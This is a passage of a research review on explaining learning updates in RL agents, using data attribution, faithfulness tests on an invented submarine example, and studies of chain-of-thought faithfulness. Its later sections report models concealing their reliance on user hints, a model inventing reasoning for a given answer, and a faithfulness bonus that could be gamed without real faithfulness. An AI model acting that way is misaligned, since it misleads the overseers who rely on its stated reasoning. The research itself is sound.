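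Replaying the recorded data without an episode can give a different verdict on whether the episode helped than if it had never happened. In an invented example, a lucky early fight makes the submarine fight more often. Most of those later fights go badly, and the submarine learns to fight less. A replay that leaves out the lucky fight still includes the bad fights that taught this lesson, so the lucky fight seems only to have done harm. If it had never happened, the submarine would have fought less and might have taken much longer to learn that fighting is a poor choice.

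Rege proves that such reversals can occur even in a problem with two actions and two rounds. His illustration is less convincing, because it relies on a reward of zero to steer the learner away from a bad action, and under the paper's own learning rule a reward of zero changes nothing. He also proves that no amount of replay data can settle the second question in general. However, the question can be answered if the learner influences later data only through its actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. One can then reweight the logged data, provided they include the kinds of episode that the changed learner would produce.

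This condition normally holds for single moves in a simulated game. It fails for choices of skill if the skills keep learning from the same episodes, because choosing "rescue" in the same state then leads to different results after the change. Treating the meta-controller as the only learner would miss this effect. Rege shows that replay and intervention nearly agree when learning rates are sufficiently small and policies keep trying every action.

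In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate a record's influence across several rounds. Their method starts with the small change in the weights that removing the record would cause and follows that change through every later learning step. One term covers the effect on later learning, and another covers the effect on later data. To test the estimates on agents that controlled two simulated walking robots, they removed subsets of the data, retrained the agents with newly collected episodes and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where a perfect score would be 1.

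| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn, the basis of Hu and colleagues' method | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than the older method, but a correlation of about 0.2 is weak. Leaving out the term for later data hardly changed the result, which fits Rege's finding about small learning rates. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the data had little time to diverge. In a lunar landing game, Liu and colleagues found that some records that looked harmful over a short period were helpful over a longer one.

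They also used the scores to filter training data in windows of up to five rounds. On average across six environments, agents needed 42.8% fewer newly collected episodes to match standard training, but the whole process took more computing time in two of them. They used a version of PPO that penalises large policy changes, to avoid the abrupt cut-off in PPO's clipping. Their derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but their experiments used Adam.

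These savings are valuable for training, but the scores are not precise enough to identify which episode caused a particular change. Filtering works if the removed records are harmful on average, whereas explaining one update requires being right about individual records. A sensible procedure would use the scores to pick a few candidate episodes and then repeat the update, leaving out one candidate at a time.

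Both groups experimented with agents that had no hierarchy. For a meta-controller, each record would cover one choice of skill and everything that happened while the skill ran. This would leave fewer records to search, and a decision log could store the advantage and batch number with each one. But a low advantage for "rescue" may reflect a bad decision or a good decision carried out by a poorly trained skill. Data attribution would identify the episode in both cases, and only a test with a better rescue skill would distinguish them.

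### Controllers that choose their own updates

Most agents update on a fixed schedule, for example after every batch, so the timing of an update needs no further explanation. In some systems, a controller decides whether and how to update while the system is running. The update is then an explicit action, which a program can record in the same way as a choice of skill.

*BriLLM-MetaPred* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with slow weights, which change only during training, and fast weights, which adapt while the model processes a text and return to their starting values at the end. At each processing step, a separate controller network chooses how thoroughly the model checks itself, how strongly to correct its internal state and how to update the fast weights. The self-check compares the result of one simulated step with that of several, and the difference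 serves as an error signal. A fixed budget limits the number of checks and updates. The controller learns through PPO.

With such a design, an engineer could log the controller's input, the latest error signal, the remaining budget and the chosen action for every fast update. They could then see that the model updated at a certain word after a large error, without reconstructing this from changes in thousands of weights. Isolating the effect of the fast updates would require a test that blocks only those updates. Comparing the model's adaptive and frozen modes would not be enough, because the frozen mode keeps the fast weights fixed but also switches off the corrections to the internal state.

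The record has limits as an explanation. It shows which update the controller chose and when, but the choice comes from a neural network, so the reason is as hard to interpret as in any other learned meta-controller. It also doesn't cover changes to the slow weights or the controller's own weights, which come from ordinary training. Finally, the controller manages computation in a language model rather than choosing among skills.

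The preprint should be read with caution. It presents the design as the first implementation of a principle that is necessary and sufficient for general cognition, a claim that rests on the group's own mathematical theory. Its main reported result is that the model predicts text about as well as a GPT model of the same size, at roughly a tenth of the scale of GPT-1, released in 2018. This is evidence that the design can be built and trained, but it doesn't support the wider claim or establish that the controller chooses its updates well. Comparing it with a controller that updates at fixed intervals, as Chadha did for the timing of commitments, would show whether the recorded choices matter.

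## Testing whether a stated reason for an update is the real one

Even a complete training log doesn't explain an update in a form that most people can use, because they want a sentence. Suppose an engineer, or a language model that has read the log, explains a change in the submarine's meta-controller like this: "surfacing was given priority because divers were lost to low oxygen". The sentence is plausible, but it may not be faithful. A faithful rationale for an update would have to meet four conditions:

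- It identifies the evidence that triggered the change.
- It identifies the alternative that the change rejected.
- It correctly predicts the effect of the change.
- It changes when the evidence changes.

### Four tests on one rationale

An engineer can test each condition if she has kept both versions of the meta-controller and everything needed to repeat the update. In this invented example, the agent learned from a batch of 200 episodes.

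| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Look for divers lost to low oxygen in the batch | 18 of 200 episodes |
| Alternative | Give both versions 1,000 saved states with low oxygen and a diver in reach | Surfacing rises from 30% to 55%, rescuing falls from 35% to 30%, fighting falls from 35% to 15% |
| Prediction | Let each version play 200 new games | Divers lost to low oxygen in 18 games before the update and 6 after |
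| Dependence | Repeat the update without the 18 episodes | Surfacing rises to 52% instead of 55% |

The evidence existed before the update, and the learning step used it. The rationale would have failed this test if the oxygen losses had come after the update or in a batch the agent never learned from.

The alternative is harder to test because the rationale doesn't specify what surfacing took priority over. Surfacing gained 25 percentage points, 20 from fighting and only 5 from rescuing, so a faithful rationale would have to mention fighting. Without that, most readers would assume that the submarine used to go after one more diver and now heads for air.

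The prediction came true, but a submarine that surfaces more often for any reason will run out of air less often. Situations where the stated reason implies no change are more informative. If the new version also surfaces more often when its oxygen tank is full, low oxygen explains at most part of the update.

Only the dependence test checks whether the stated reason caused the update, and the rationale does badly on it. To judge whether a difference of 3 points matters, the engineer repeats the test 20 times, each time leaving out 18 randomly chosen episodes instead of the 18 with oxygen losses. If surfacing then ends up anywhere between 51% and 56%, the oxygen losses mattered no more than any other 18 episodes. She should also give the log without the oxygen losses to whoever wrote the rationale. If a language model wrote it and produces the same sentence again, the sentence did not come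 from the log.

Low oxygen could still be the real cause despite this failure. If 40 other episodes contained near misses that taught the same lesson, removing the 18 would change little. To check, the engineer could repeat the update leaving out both groups, or repeat it without the penalty for running out of air.

The evidence and prediction tests take the least compute because they require no repeated training, but an engineer who ran only those two would have accepted this rationale.

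### Why updates resist this kind of explanation

A person who changes a rule may have compared two options and picked one for a reason. A gradient step instead sums many small contributions, without comparing "surface earlier" with an alternative such as "start fewer long rescues". In an explanation of the update, the rejected alternative can therefore only be whichever choice lost probability, and "because" refers to one group of contributions in the sum.

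Several explanations can also fit exactly the same change. In the earlier example of a learning step with three episodes, the submarine surfaced once with great success and fought twice with mixed results. This moved the logits for surfacing, fighting and rescuing by +1.50, −1.00 and −0.50. The following batch moves them by the same amounts, although the submarine never surfaces to any benefit:

| Episode | Surface | Fight | Rescue |
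|---|---|---|---|
| Fought, advantage −2.5 | +0.83 | −1.67 | +0.83 |
| Rescued, advantage −2 | +0.67 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| Any choice, advantage 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

"Surfacing went well" is a fair summary of the original batch, and "fighting and rescuing went badly" is a fair one of this batch. Both batches turn the same old weights into the same new weights, so nobody can tell which rationale is right without the data, but PPO agents normally discard each batch after using it.

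### What has to be recorded during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) make a related argument about actions in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They want to explain an action by the future states the agent expects, and argue that these states cannot be recovered from its Q-values if several policies are equally good. In their example, the agent can first go up or down, and either move leads to a choice between rewards of 2 and 1. Both first moves are worth 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't reveal which route the agent expects to take.

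Their solution is to collect the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a "belief map" H(s, a), which estimates how often it will visit each state and take each action from then on, with later visits discounted:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The rule is the ordinary Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward. Multiplying each entry of the learned map by the reward for that state and action and summing the results gives exactly Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues prove this for values stored in a table, if the map and the Q-values both start at zero. Neural networks start from random weights, so the guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning.

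One blackjack agent, trained on a small fixed set of experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it had learned to expect to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did. Simulating games from the same hand would not reveal this expectation, because simulation only shows what is likely to happen.

The proof doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that no post hoc method could produce such explanations, because it covers only methods that see just the values, in problems with several equally good policies. In the example, anyone who also knows where each move leads can find the route by starting with either first move and following the highest values.

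The argument also concerns the expected results of actions, not the causes of updates. Saving a belief map with each version would show how an update changed what the agent expects, but not which episodes were responsible. An engineer needs the batch itself to identify those episodes, as the example of the two batches with identical totals shows.

### An agent that writes down its subgoal

Language models can state their goals in words as they act. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write KEEP or SWITCH, its current subgoal, and one action at every turn. If it keeps the subgoal, it has to copy the old wording exactly. A single model produces all three outputs, but it acts as a meta-controller when it chooses the subgoal and decides whether to keep or switch it.

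The agent completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method completed 90.8% and 75.2%. In one household task, the agent wrote the subgoal "find and cool a cup", kept it while searching three countertops, and switched subgoals once it had picked up a cup.

An observer can thus see what the agent is supposed to be doing and when it changes its subgoal. However, the format has no field for the reason for a switch, and a full explanation would have to mention a penalty used in training. The agent receives this small penalty on every turn that it keeps its subgoal, the reverse of the deliberation cost in option-critic, which penalizes switching. In a smaller version of the model, success in the household tasks was 76.6% without the penalty and 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3.

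A program could log a numerical reason for each switch, because training already estimates how much the agent gains by switching:

gain = V(s) when choosing a new subgoal − V(s) when continuing with the old one

As in option-critic, this number shapes the decision during training, but the agent doesn't use it when deciding. The log would therefore still need the checks that Chadha applied to revision scores.

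It is also uncertain how strongly the written subgoal directs the actions. Peng and colleagues call the subgoals interpretable and support this with example runs. When they gave the same three-part format to an agent trained with ordinary PPO, its success rate rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. This shows that writing subgoals affects how an agent learns or acts, but not that the content of a particular subgoal matters. A direct test would be to replace "find and cool a cup" with "find and heat a cup" and check whether the agent heads for the microwave instead of the fridge.

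The policy updates are as opaque as before. Each turn adds one term to the learning step for the decision to keep or switch the subgoal, one for the action and, after a switch, one for the new subgoal. A round of training collects 128 household episodes of up to 50 turns each, so it can produce up to 19,200 terms.

### What reasoning models leave out

A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, could supply the missing reason. Researchers often test such reasoning by deliberately adding something that could change the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) added a sentence to each question in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. It kept a case if the model was wrong without the hint, gave the suggested answer with it, and never mentioned the hint in its reasoning. It excluded only three candidate cases because the model admitted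 deferring to the user. This suggests that such admissions were rare, although the count alone doesn't give a rate.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, though far from perfect.

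Other work compares the text with the network's activations. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before a model had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic traced the computation inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trace showed, but the text did not, that the model had sometimes invented a chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

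*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that explains a policy update after the fact doesn't need the explanation to carry out the update, so the first finding gives little reason to expect the explanation to be faithful.

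*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. The method translates each layer's computation into words as the model writes, and a classifier uses features of these translations to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translations are themselves post hoc explanations, so they need testing too.

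These studies all concern reasons for an answer, but planting a cause would also work for updates. An engineer could run one update with the original penalty for losing a diver and another with the penalty doubled, then ask for a rationale for the difference between the results. Because she knows the cause, she can mark the rationale right or wrong.

### Training a model to reason faithfully

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward faithful reasoning directly. Their task resembles the decision to keep or switch a skill. A language model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or to stay silent. Speaking up is right at only about 13% of these points. The model, Qwen3-8B, can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The reward for the version that reasons was

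reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The dependence term, dep, is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning off partway changes its decision. A correct decision earns 1, or 1.3 if it depended on the reasoning after the cutoff.

The bonus did not meaningfully improve performance. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.549 after training with the bonus. These differences are within the variation between training runs. The training algorithm may have been an obstacle, because it compares eight attempts at the same decision and the model learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. Making the attempts more varied reduced the share of such groups from about 15 in 16 to 3 in 16, but performance still didn't improve.

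The reasoning didn't become more faithful either. Measuring this required a control, because disturbing the reasoning in any way can change the decision. In the original model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Mendi and Bent use the difference of 12.6 percentage points to estimate how much the content of the reasoning matters.

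| Training | Difference in each run (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Accuracy only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Accuracy with faithfulness bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

No trained model exceeded the original. The bonus had no filler control, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text contained. Rewarding rationales for updates could likewise raise their scores on a faithfulness test without making them more faithful.

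The trained models did get better at describing the situation. The kind of problem they mentioned in their reasoning matched the correct label in 47.4% of cases after training with the bonus, up from 37.8%. These figures are rough, because two people who labelled a sample of the reasoning agreed only 38.3% of the time. Still, an engineer reading the rationales might have concluded that the training had worked.

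Other results are more favourable to written reasoning. Before the model began to reason, probes predicted its decision barely better than a classifier that saw only the conversation (AUROC of 0.66 against 0.63). After the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.98. In this test, the model apparently reached its decision while reasoning rather than justifying one it had already made. On longer, more realistic conversations, however, the probes found some early sign of the decision.

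Readable reasoning also had a drawback. A version trained to answer immediately scored 0.620 and missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the original model with reasoning. The study used one set of synthetic conversations and applied reinforcement learning only to Qwen3-8B.

### Language models as explainers and judges

A separate language model can also explain an agent that doesn't use language. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a small spacecraft. Each model received a description of the task, the agent's state and action, and numerical estimates of how much each input had influenced the action. People scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness (correct logic and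 physics) and for fidelity (use of the most influential inputs).

| Model and method, landing task | Soundness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, repeated criticism and revision | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, one attempt | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, after training on 500 examples | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the reasoning model o1-preview already had a perfect score. But "fidelity" here is weaker than faithfulness, because the test checked only whether the explainer used the list of influential inputs it was given. If the list was wrong about the agent, an explanation with a perfect score would repeat the mistake.

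Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the scoring. Three models voted on each explanation, and their verdict on soundness matched the human score 76.3% of the time. Always giving the top score would have matched almost as often, 74.7% of the time, because people had given it to 148 of the 198 explanations. The models gave the same rating as people to only 1 of the 12 explanations that people had rated as partly sound.

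The researchers traced these errors to two biases. The judges gave full marks to fluent explanations that contained a few correct statements, even if other parts were vague or missing. They also took wording too literally, treating "assists rightward movement" as contradicting "increases rightward movement". The literal misreadings largely disappeared when the judge and the explainer came from the same model family, so a score can depend on which model judges.

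A bias towards fluent, partly correct explanations would be a serious problem for update rationales. The sentence about divers and low oxygen is fluent, the losses it mentions are real, and the effect it implies occurred. A judge with this bias would probably approve the sentence even though the losses did not cause the update.

### Readable updates or tested explanations

One way to make stated reasons testable is to allow only updates that follow a readable rule, such as "If the submarine loses divers to low oxygen in more than 5% of the last 200 games, raise the oxygen level at which it surfaces from 10 to 15." The evidence is the count of losses, and the rejected alternative is to leave the level at 10. Anyone can lower the count to 5% of games or less and check that the update no longer happens. Only the prediction that the update will improve the agent still needs a trial, because an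 update can happen for the stated reason and make the agent worse.

The main drawback is that people have to anticipate every kind of change. With this rule, the system could never learn that the submarine should fight less when its tank is half empty. Like the rules of NEXUS, this rule also depends on accurate inputs. If the skills keep learning through gradient steps, those updates stay opaque. Any loss in performance is harder to predict. Readable reasoning made the model in *Why2Speak* worse at its task, but the written rules of NEXUS did not lower its scores in Seaquest.

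The other response is to let the agent learn freely and test the explanations afterwards. This keeps improvements that nobody thought of, but someone has to store everything needed to repeat each update that might need explaining. The dependence test for the submarine took 21 repeated updates, one without the oxygen losses and 20 with random omissions. Testing one rationale for each of the 150 rounds in which Peng and colleagues trained their agent would take 3,150 repeated updates. A failed test shows that a rationale is wrong but doesn't supply a better one. Engineers can run fewer tests by checking only important updates, but they may not know which ones are important until something goes wrong.

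The two approaches can be combined by treating each learned update as a proposal. A readable rule could install a new version only if, in 200 test games, it loses fewer divers than the old one and scores at least as many points. "The new version replaced the old one because it passed both checks" would be a faithful rationale for installing it, but would not explain why the learning step produced that version.
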